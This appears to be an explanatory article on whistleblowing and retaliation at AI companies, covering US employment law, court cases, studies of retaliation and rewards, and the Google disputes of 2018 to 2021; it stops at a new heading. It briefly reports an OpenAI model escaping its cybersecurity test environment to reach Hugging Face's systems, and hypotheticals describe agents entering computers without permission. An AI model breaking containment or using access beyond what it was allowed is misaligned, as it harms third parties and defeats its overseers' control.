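# Whistleblowing, anonymous sources and retaliation at AI companies

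## Whistleblowing, leaks and the US law that existed before AI-specific rules

Whistleblowing at AI companies is the reporting of suspected wrongdoing or danger by current or former workers. Engineers and safety researchers at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models and read the logs when something goes wrong, so they often know about a hazard before any regulator does. Some tell a manager, and some tell a government agency, an outside safety group or a journalist. Many who talk to journalists do so only on condition of anonymity.

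US employment law largely determines what AI companies may do to employees who blow the whistle or leak information, because most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, many of them in California. Until California enacted SB 53, a statute for AI developers, in 2025, employees had to rely on general laws that legislators had written to deal with accounting fraud, unpaid wages, union-busting and stolen trade secrets. Those laws still matter in most disputes, and they leave gaps where few employees would expect them.

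### Four ways of telling someone

Suppose a researcher finds that a model has been accessing computers outside its test environment. She can email her manager or the company's ethics hotline, which keeps the information inside the firm. She can write to a government body, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the regulator of US financial markets), a state attorney general or a congressional committee. She can take her logs to an outside organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Or she can call a reporter. If the reporter knows who she is and agrees not to publish her name, she becomes an anonymous source, but that promise binds only the reporter, and her employer can still try to identify her.

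In ordinary speech, a whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and the researcher could qualify by any of these routes. A leak is the unauthorised passing of internal information to an outsider, whatever the motive, so handing the logs to a safety group or a reporter is usually a leak too. The term "protected disclosure" is narrower and covers only reports whose content and recipient make it illegal to punish the person who made them. The same phone call can be both whistleblowing and a leak and still have no legal protection. California's own definition of a whistleblower does not cover the phone call. A notice for staff at CSUDH, a public university in the state, defines a whistleblower as an employee who goes to a government agency, a superior, a colleague with power to fix the problem or a public inquiry.

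Under at-will employment, the default in every US state except Montana, a private employer can generally dismiss a worker who has no fixed-term or union contract at any time, for a good reason, a bad reason or none. The First Amendment doesn't prevent this, because it restricts the government and not private companies. A dismissed researcher therefore has to show that the company acted for a reason that a legislature or a court has prohibited, and unfair treatment alone is not enough. Retaliation (dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, threats or other harm that an employer imposes because someone reported a concern) is prohibited only if the report was a protected disclosure.

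### What the general laws cover

For most employees of AI companies, the first law to check is the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024). It forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. This test, which lawyers usually call reasonable belief, protects her even if she turns out to be wrong.

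The statute protects employees even when reporting problems is part of their job, as it is for most safety researchers. It also protects an employee whose employer suspects she may report something in future, and one who refuses to take part in an illegal activity. A company may not adopt a policy that prevents such reports. An employee who wins can collect a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation on top of other remedies, and the court may award her lawyers' fees. According to CalChamber, the employers' association, firing someone for reporting this kind of violation would probably count as wrongful termination against public policy even without the statute.

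Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. At an AI developer, training methods, model designs and unpublished test results could all be trade secrets, so a company can often at least argue that this exception covers the documents supporting an employee's warning.

Congress passed the main federal statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that often fired employees who tried to report its fraud internally. The act's whistleblower section, § 1514A of the U.S. Code, bars retaliation by companies with publicly traded securities, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of federal law on shareholder fraud. They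 may report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or internal investigator. Employees have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department takes more than 180 days to decide, they can sue in federal court and ask for a jury, even if their contracts contain an arbitration clause. Employees who win get their jobs back, with back pay, interest and costs.

Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fall under this act, but a developer that has never sold shares to the public generally does not. The warning must also be about fraud, so the act does not cover a warning that a model is dangerous. It might cover a warning that the company is assuring shareholders of a model's safety when its own tests indicate otherwise.

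Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides were Boeing auditors who worked on the company's compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* reporter contacted them in 2007, and both eventually gave the reporter company information. Boeing investigated and dismissed them. They argued that the act protected them because a newspaper story may eventually "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, which is the act's wording. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this argument in 2011. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Silverman wrote that "Leaks to the media are not protected" and that the act covers disclosures only to the recipients it lists.

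After the financial crisis of 2008 Congress added the Dodd-Frank Act, which is more generous. The Congressional Research Service notes that an employee can go straight to court, has longer to sue, and can recover double back pay. The act can also apply to private companies, including an AI firm that misleads its investors. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, had reported suspected violations only to senior management before the company fired him in 2014. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2018 that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, as the ABA Journal's *Whistleblowers aren't protected by Dodd-Frank absent SEC complaint, Supreme Court rules* reported. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that Congress had required whistleblowers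 to "tell the SEC".

This leaves an awkward incentive. Companies generally want employees to raise concerns inside first. An employee who does as they ask, and loses her job before she has written to the SEC, has lost the better remedy. (A separate SEC rule, 21F-17, bars companies from using contracts to stop people contacting the agency.)

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. It doesn't require them to suspect a violation of law or to complain to a particular recipient, so workers who jointly take a complaint about their conditions to the press can keep their protection. The act excludes supervisors and managers, and usually doesn't protect an employee who speaks purely for herself. Employees can also lose protection if they attack the company's product in a way that has no tie to a labour dispute.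 The act easily covers a group letter about punishing hours before a launch, but is much harder to apply to one about the model's danger to the public. A similar California law, section 232.5, forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing information about working conditions, according to the California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

The last of the general laws is a federal immunity from liability under trade secret law. It protects anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers secrets filed in court under seal. The immunity applies to both criminal and civil liability, but it does not protect an employee from being fired, so she needs one of the other statutes for that.

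| Law | Manager | Government | Outside organisation | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | Federal agencies and Congress | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only with a report to the SEC | The SEC | No | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Joint action on working conditions | The same | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Trade-secret immunity | Not needed | Yes, in confidence | Only a lawyer | No |

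The two right-hand columns are nearly empty, and some lawyers think they should be. Commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in autumn 2026, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and that in his opinion there probably shouldn't be one. He added that the lack of protection did not make the dismissals right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him at length.

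### The gap: dangers that break no law

The larger problem is that these laws may not cover an employee's concern, even if the employee reports it to the right recipient. Apart from the labour act, every law above requires a suspected violation of some statute or rule, and much of what worries AI researchers violates none. No general US law forbids a company from training a model that might help someone build a weapon, or from shortening its safety tests because a competitor is about to launch. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

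Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give an example from that year. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body. Protection is weakest before the intrusion, when a warning could still prevent it, because the employee can then point only to a poorly secured test environment, which is legal. Once the model has entered another company's computers, she can plausibly believe that somebody has broken a law against computer intrusion.

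Federal civil servants have had better protection for decades. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2302*, they may disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not it breaks a law. A complaint about a lawful policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals such a danger, a legal violation or serious mismanagement. Congress has occasionally extended similar protection beyond the civil service. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* describes one case, the 2009 economic stimulus act, which covered private employers that took stimulus money, but only for dangers related to the use of that money. A permanent law for employees of federal contractors has similar wording, and several AI companies hold federal contracts, but it is doubtful that the law would cover a danger unrelated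 to the contract.

Protecting only reports of illegal conduct has a real advantage, because a court can look up what the law forbids. Competent researchers on the same team often disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and an employer may reasonably fear that every lost argument about a launch date will become a whistleblower claim. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have long applied the danger standard without requiring a catastrophe first. That fairly answers whether the standard is workable, but the courts' experience comes mostly from government offices, where employees have other job protections and no commercial secrets to disclose. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states, which usually protect only reports of legal violations. Pending federal bills would put the danger standard into a law for AI employees.

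### Proving retaliation

Showing that a disclosure was protected is only the first step in an employee's case. Companies seldom put in writing that they fired someone for raising a warning. They cite poor performance, a reorganisation or a broken rule, and the reason they give is often true but incomplete. The result then depends on what each side has to prove and to what standard. US civil courts mostly use "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a much stricter standard that means roughly "highly probable".

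The older method takes its name from a 1973 Supreme Court case, *McDonnell Douglas*. The employee first presents evidence that could support a finding of retaliation. The employer then states a legitimate reason for its decision, and the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext. Whistleblower statutes such as Sarbanes-Oxley replace this with a test that favours the employee. She must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a "contributing factor" in the decision, though it need not be the main one. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. Congress first devised this test in 1989 for civil servants because it thought the existing burden on them was excessive.

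*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022) shows the difference between the two tests. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Californian hardware stores. He said his supervisor ordered him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that the stores would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the ethics hotline. Some months later PPG fired him, citing missed sales targets and bad evaluations, both on record. A federal judge applied *McDonnell Douglas* and ruled for PPG before trial because Lawson could not show that the reasons were a pretext. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the appeal depended on which test applied and put the question to California's highest court. Justice Kruger answered that claims under section 1102.5 follow the contributing-factor test, as a state statute had prescribed since 2003.

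Trevor Murray's lawsuit against the bank UBS raised the question of how much a whistleblower must prove about the employer's state of mind. Murray wrote research for UBS clients, and SEC rules required him to certify that the views in it were his own. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research. The supervisor, who had recently given him a very strong review, told him to write "what the business line wanted" and then recommended cutting his post. UBS fired him in February 2012 and blamed a bad market and a $2 billion trading loss. Murray won $903,300 at a jury trial, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent".

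In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer that fires a person because of a protected report breaks the law even if it bears him no ill will, and even if it sincerely thinks he would be happier elsewhere. To assess the employer's defence, the justices recommended asking whether the company would still have fired the same employee, with the same record, if he had not made the report. Justice Samuel Alito added in a concurrence that intent is still relevant, because the report must have been one of the employer's reasons.

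UBS also objected to the trial judge's explanation that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of three judges agreed with the bank and vacated the verdict again. They held that the report must actually have helped to cause the firing. If a company merely consults a lawyer before dismissing someone who has complained, the complaint has affected how the dismissal came about but has not contributed to it. In his Supreme Court petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), Murray said that eight other appeals courts use the broader wording. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the justices declined on 24 November 2025 to hear the case, which left Murray without a verdict nearly fourteen years after UBS fired him. The Second Circuit's narrower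 reading binds federal courts in New York but not those in California.

California has also made the first step of proving retaliation easier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of a bill on retaliation, reports that the bill's author cited a state report in which just over 90% of retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner were dismissed, and blamed the burden of proof for much of this. The figure covers every kind of workplace complaint and doesn't show how many of the dismissed ones had merit. The bill passed in 2023 and took effect on 1 January 2024. If an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, the law now presumes retaliation until the employer produces evidence of another reason. The law firm LCW notes that these acts include some whistleblowing under section 1102.5. The committee said that a company could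 still fire a worker it catches stealing the day after a complaint.

### An invented case

An engineer at a privately held AI company in San Francisco writes to her manager on 1 March. She believes that the company's new agent has been logging into other firms' servers without permission, in breach of computer-crime law, and she attaches the logs. On 9 March her manager tells the personnel department in a message that she "is going to keep making trouble about the agent." On 22 March the company fires her, saying that she copied internal files to her own laptop against policy, which is true. Over the previous two years the company had caught five other engineers doing the same. It dismissed three and gave two a written warning.

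Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect her, because the company is private and her report was not about fraud. Section 1102.5 does, because she told a person with authority over her and had good grounds to suspect a violation. No court would put numbers on the evidence, but as a rough estimate, the manager's message makes it perhaps 70% likely that the warning played some part in the decision. The record of the other five suggests a 60% chance that the company would have fired her for the copying alone.

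She probably loses under *McDonnell Douglas*, because the breach was real, the company has dismissed most people who committed it, and she must prove that it was a pretext. She probably wins on the same evidence under the contributing-factor test. Seventy per cent is more likely than not, so the burden moves to the company, and a 60% chance that it would have fired her anyway falls far short of clear and convincing evidence. The 90-day presumption also helps her, because only three weeks passed, but that message makes it almost unnecessary.

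Small changes in the facts could change this outcome. If the company had dismissed all five of the others, it could probably meet even the stricter burden. If the manager had written only "check with legal first, she has just complained", a court that followed the Second Circuit might find no contributing factor. If the copied files contained trade secrets, the company would invoke the exception in section 1102.5, and the federal immunity would not protect her, because she sent nothing to the government or a lawyer.

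Suppose instead that the agent had not broken into anything. Her 1 March email warns that the next version will probably be able to, that the planned tests are too short to find out, and that people could get hurt. Even if she is right, she has not reported a violation of law, so section 1102.5 does not apply, the burden of proof never shifts to the company, and it can fire her on 22 March without giving a reason.

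## What studies of other industries show about retaliation and reporting

The engineer in the last example has no legal protection, but her company might not fire her either. There are too few public cases at AI companies to estimate how often employers punish people who report a problem, or how many others keep quiet for fear of it. Researchers have counted cases in other industries, mostly involving accounting fraud, false bills to the US government and workplace injuries. Their estimates of the share of people who suffered retaliation for reporting range from about a fifth to more than four fifths, and much of the difference comes from whom they counted.

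### How often employers retaliate

The lowest figure for retaliation comes from the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 45% of US workers in that survey had seen wrongdoing, and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation, up from about 15% in 2009. The survey is probably the best guide to the ordinary risk, because it can include workers whose complaint was minor or whose boss fixed the problem. But it measures perceptions, and some employees may mistake a deserved bad review for retaliation or never learn that they were denied a promotion because of their report.

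The highest figure, 82%, comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, excluded those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million, and searched roughly 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees accounted for 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors accounted for about 10% and the SEC for 7%.

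In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of the 17 employees who were named, 14 lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities who found the problem through his work on operational safety, said afterwards, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

Seventeen cases is a small sample, and some of the 14 counted as retaliation are odd examples. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, received a 27-month prison sentence. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of ICG, left after forcing the company to reveal its problems, and was running another company within a year. Where employees had sued for wrongful dismissal, Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had fired them for speaking up or they had spoken up to get back at the company for firing them.

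Samples built from lawsuits and news stories also leave out people who stayed silent. Dyck and colleagues reason that those who spoke expected to end up better off, so a typical employee would fare even worse after speaking up than their figures suggest. That may be right, but their sample also leaves out employees whose managers listened and stopped the fraud before it became public, and those employees presumably fared better.

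*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample, the court papers of 897 employees who had complained inside the company before suing under the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Of these employees, 37% said that the company had fired them, 16% described harassment, 10% threats and 6% a demotion. About 20% described no retaliation. Most said that the company had ignored the problem, and 6% said that it had opened an investigation. These figures rest on the plaintiffs' own accounts. An employee whose company had treated her well and repaid the money would have had little reason to sue, so the rate of retaliation among all internal complaints is probably lower than the 80% found here.

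The same study has more encouraging evidence about what happened later. Dey and colleagues found the profiles of 89 whistleblowers from listed companies on a professional networking site. They had spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs, and 52% had moved to a job at least as good as the old one. The researchers also used public records to compare 86 of them with colleagues of similar age and position at the same firm. After suing, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7% to 9% lower, which the researchers estimate is equivalent to losing up to about $6,500 a year. They were no more likely to divorce or get into trouble with the law. Neighbourhood income is a crude substitute for salary, and people who never worked again may not keep an online profile. Still, this looks more like a setback than the end of a career. Senior managers were the exception, as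 none of the six in the sample found a next job as good as the one they had left.

### Whether fear keeps people silent

In the 2011 survey, 46% of workers who saw wrongdoing and did not report it gave fear of retaliation as a reason. People may find fear easier to admit than indifference, so economists have looked for events that changed the cost of losing a job and checked whether complaints changed too.

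Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied the effect of large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce what a worker loses if she is fired but don't change the hazards at her workplace. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that the additional complaints had substance. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. That figure is an extrapolation, since no benefit increase comes close to replacing a job, and it is less precise than the decimal place implies. It does suggest that many justified complaints go unmade.

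A cut in benefits seems to have the opposite effect. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) examines North Carolina, which halved its unemployment insurance after the 2008 financial crisis. The selectivity of sexual harassment charges then rose by more than 30%, meaning that workers held back weaker cases they would previously have filed. These two studies are better evidence of a chilling effect (employees staying silent because they have seen someone punished or fear punishment themselves) than any questionnaire, because they measure what workers did. However, they show it only for complaints to government agencies, and mostly for workers to whom unemployment benefits matter.

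Companies' own records show how much reporting never reaches an agency or a court. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms, along with how long managers took to review them and what they concluded. Welch told the FCPA Compliance Report, a publication for corporate compliance staff, that companies with more active internal reporting systems faced fewer major lawsuits, paid less to settle them and had fewer employees go to outside authorities.

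NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018) promoted an earlier draft of the study as proof of a clear link between hotline use and business performance. NAVEX sells hotlines and supplied the data, so it had a commercial interest in a favorable result. The correlation could arise because hotlines prevent trouble, or because employees use hotlines more at companies that are already well run. Either way, the correlation is a good reason not to treat a large number of internal complaints as a sign of a bad company. Because the records are anonymous, nobody can use them to find out what later happened to the people who reported.

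### Protection and false reports

If fear silences people, legal protection should lead more of them to report wrongdoing. It could also attract complaints from people who have nothing to report, such as an employee who expects to be fired for poor work and files a complaint to make that harder. Researchers can rarely separate these two effects in field data because nobody knows for certain which complaints were true, but they can in laboratory experiments, where the experimenter knows whether each complaint is true.

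In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) set up a game in which managers could misbehave, employees could report them and prosecutors decided whether to investigate. When protection was easy to get and depended only on what the employee believed, both true and false reports increased. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate any report, which weakened deterrence. Requiring facts for protection reduced these effects. In the revised version, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), protection again increased reporting, but it didn't improve detection and deterrence as the theory predicted, and false claims only partly explained why.

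This is relevant to the "reasonable belief" test in most US statutes. But the experiment probably exaggerates how many people would lie, because a real engineer who makes up a hazard risks their career and professional reputation, and players in a laboratory don't.

Evidence from real workplaces is more favourable. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) compared injuries as US states adopted the public policy exception, which bars employers from firing someone for a reason that offends public policy. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of the rule explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The exception also protects workers who claim compensation for an injury, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to whistleblowing. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley protections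 made employees more active in revealing fraud. Employees revealed 18% of detected frauds before the act and 13% after it, but only 38 cases came after the act, too few for a firm conclusion.

The field studies deserve more weight than the laboratory experiments on whether protecting whistleblowers does any good. The experiments are most useful as a warning that protection is likely to work less well when investigators can't tell a sound report from a mistaken one. That is less of a problem for a safety inspector, who can visit a factory and see whether a machine has a guard.

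### What financial awards do

An award can compensate whistleblowers for damage to their careers and may encourage people to report who otherwise wouldn't. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, reviewed the theory and noted that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. The usual worries are that employees will invent claims or bypass the company's own channels to get the money.

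Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The healthcare figure comes from only 17 cases, of which employees exposed seven. Dey and colleagues had a better test, using three appeals-court decisions between 1994 and 2007 that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative for whistleblowers in some parts of the country but not others. Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more suits, and the Justice Department investigated them for longer. A slightly larger share ended in a settlement, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract baseless claims. Employees also did not become less likely to complain inside the company first.

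In experiments reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that rewards made people more willing to report a manager whose law-breaking helped the firm and harmed the public, without substantially displacing their concern for what others would think. The version accepted by *Management Science* adds that public scrutiny encourages reporting when the public can see the harm and discourages it when the public cannot. Scrutiny might therefore discourage people from warning about an accident that has not happened yet.

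Offering money can also discourage people from reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues turned up for work, and offered some of them payment. Payment could discourage reporting when employees knew that absent colleagues might face penalties, because they disliked profiting from harm to others. Reporting a teammate for absence is very different from reporting a company for endangering the public, but an AI researcher might also dislike being paid for a warning that would get a colleague fired.

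The SEC runs the best-known US award programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected when original information leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million. In fiscal 2025 it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). A few very large cases can change the total substantially, so one low year is weak evidence of a decline. But Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet, reports in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* that the agency then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

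The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those, there were roughly 300 tips for every award. That ratio doesn't measure a tip's chance of success, because awards usually concern tips from years earlier, but an employee would be unwise to count on being paid. In one 2025 case, the SEC approved an award to a whistleblower who had substantially advanced an investigation, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money from the defendant.

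### What speaking up could cost: an example with invented figures

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million in unvested equity, shares she will receive over the next three years only if she stays. She is thinking of reporting that the company has misled investors about a safety test, and there is a 30% chance that the company fires her for it. She would then spend a year out of work and find a similar job, where a new grant of shares would replace $1 million of what she had lost. Being fired would cost her $400,000 in salary and $2 million in equity, so the expected cost of reporting is 30% of $2.4 million, or $720,000. Without any equity, it would be $120,000.

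The table changes one thing at a time. For the court remedies, it assumes she has a 50% chance of winning if the company fires her.

| What changes | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $720,000 |
| She reports anonymously, and the company has a one-in-three chance of identifying her | $240,000 |
| The same, but only five people knew about the test, so the chance is 80% | $576,000 |
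| A court can award back pay | $660,000 |
| A court can award double back pay | $600,000 |
| A court can give her back her job, her pay and her lost shares | $360,000 |
| She has a 5% chance of a $4 million award | $520,000 |

Back pay barely helps the whistleblower, because most of what she stands to lose is not pay. Reinstatement halves her loss, but only if it includes the shares. Without them, it leaves her about as well off as back pay alone would.

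Remedies also take time. *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, published in 2020 by the workers' rights group NELP, cites a government audit of OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates many retaliation complaints. Investigations took 279 days on average, up from 150 in 2010, and an investigation is only the first stage. In October 2024, OSHA announced that a federal judge had ordered the railway company CSX to pay $453,000 and reinstate two employees who had raised safety concerns in 2017.

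The award is worth $200,000 on average, but the whistleblower has a 95% chance of getting nothing, and someone with a mortgage may give that risk more weight than the average. Combined with anonymity in a large team and full reinstatement, the award would turn her expected cost into an expected gain of $80,000. These figures leave out legal fees, stress and demotions, as well as the value she places on having warned people.

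If her concern were a danger that breaks no law, usually only the two rows about anonymity would still apply. She would then have a strong reason to stay anonymous, no matter whom she told.

### How AI companies differ

The equity is the clearest difference. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees with a financial stake in the company behaved more like investors, and found that accounting for this didn't change their results. But they counted an employee as having a large stake if average option holdings at her company exceeded $6,699 per person, so we can infer almost nothing from their finding about someone with $3 million at risk. Unemployment benefits, which influenced the workers in Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's study, would hardly affect her decision. Equity can also discourage a report even when nobody retaliates. If her warning delayed a launch and the shares fell by 5%, she would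 lose $150,000, more than the expected loss of salary in the example.

Whistleblowers in older industries could often find work in a different industry. Of those Dey and colleagues traced, 42% had changed industry by the time of their most recent job. A specialist in training very large models has only a handful of possible employers, and their managers often know one another, so a reputation for reporting outside the company could follow her. But these companies also compete fiercely for experienced researchers, and a well-known researcher might be out of work for weeks rather than a year. For a junior employee or a specialist in safety testing, the small number of employers probably matters more than this competition.

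Small teams make anonymity less valuable, as the 80% row shows. A warehouse worker who calls a hotline about a blocked fire exit is hard to identify because hundreds of people might have seen it. When only five people have seen an evaluation result, the company can often guess who passed it on, and it may wrongly suspect a colleague. Warnings about AI models are also harder for outsiders to check, because an official may need help from the company the warning concerns. This makes the investigators' problem in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment more serious.

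Finally, many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose visas depend on their employer. One who loses her job may have only weeks to find another company to sponsor her before she must leave the country, and her family may have to leave with her. This makes dismissal more harmful, and the figures in the example don't include that harm. A court might award her back pay years later, when she could be living in another country.

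## 2018 to 2023: disputes at Google and OpenAI, and how reporters use anonymous sources

The first large disputes between an AI company and its staff were at Google in 2018, where thousands of employees protested together and signed their names. An engineer who reports a concern alone, by contrast, has good reason to stay anonymous.

In March 2018 Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying AI software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025. In August 2018 The Intercept published leaked plans for Dragonfly, a censored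 search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a protest against it, and Google later abandoned the project. Only a few hundred people at Google had known about Dragonfly, so most of the signers could not have objected until somebody broke confidentiality.

A company can dismiss a few organisers more easily than 3,000 employees. In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in protests. It told staff that the four had searched for and shared documents outside their own work, but the four said Google was punishing them for organising. A year later lawyers for the federal labour board accused Google of unlawfully monitoring and dismissing workers who had been organising, which Google denied.

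### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In autumn 2020 they and several co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on very large language models. They argued that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb the prejudices in their training text, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if managers would not meet her conditions, she would agree a leaving date with them. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in AI research, complaining that the company silenced people from marginalised groups. On 2 December a manager replied that Google was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of her email to the list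 were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff she had resigned. He said her group had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

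The emails show that Gebru offered to leave on certain conditions, but Google chose the date, and its manager cited her message to colleagues as the reason for the hurry. What she wrote therefore played some part in her departure, whatever one calls it. The general laws would still have done little to help her. Her paper described nothing illegal, and the labour act excludes managers. Discrimination law protects some complaints about unequal treatment, but no court has ruled on hers.

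In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's account, saying its systems had detected thousands of files going to several outside accounts. According to press reports, she had been using a script to search her messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google fired her in February, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules and taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

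Both accounts could be true. Mitchell may have broken a rule that Google would have enforced less strictly against someone who had not just criticised the company. A court would test this by comparing her case with those of other employees who had moved files, but Google has not published a record of such cases.

### California's Silenced No More Act

Many companies ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising the company, even with public information. Ifeoma Ozoma, who left the social media company Pinterest in 2020, publicly accused it of race and sex discrimination although she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. A 2018 California law stopped companies from using legal settlements to hide sexual harassment or sex discrimination, but it did not cover race. Ozoma worked with state senator Connie Leyva on a bill to close that gap, the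 Silenced No More Act, which took effect on 1 January 2022.

Under the act, a settlement of a lawsuit or an official complaint can't keep the facts of unlawful workplace harassment or discrimination secret. The rule for exit agreements is broader. A company can't use one to stop a former employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. It must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. It may still protect trade secrets and keep the amount of a settlement confidential.

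The campaign for the act grew out of harassment and discrimination cases, and legislators limited it to conduct that was already illegal, so it did not cover safety concerns. There is little sign that anyone was thinking about them in 2021. If a departing engineer's contract forbade criticism, the act would protect her if she described a racist manager, but not if she told someone that the company had cut its safety tests from six weeks to one. OpenAI used much the same gap in its exit agreements, which became public in 2024.

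### Terms between a reporter and a source

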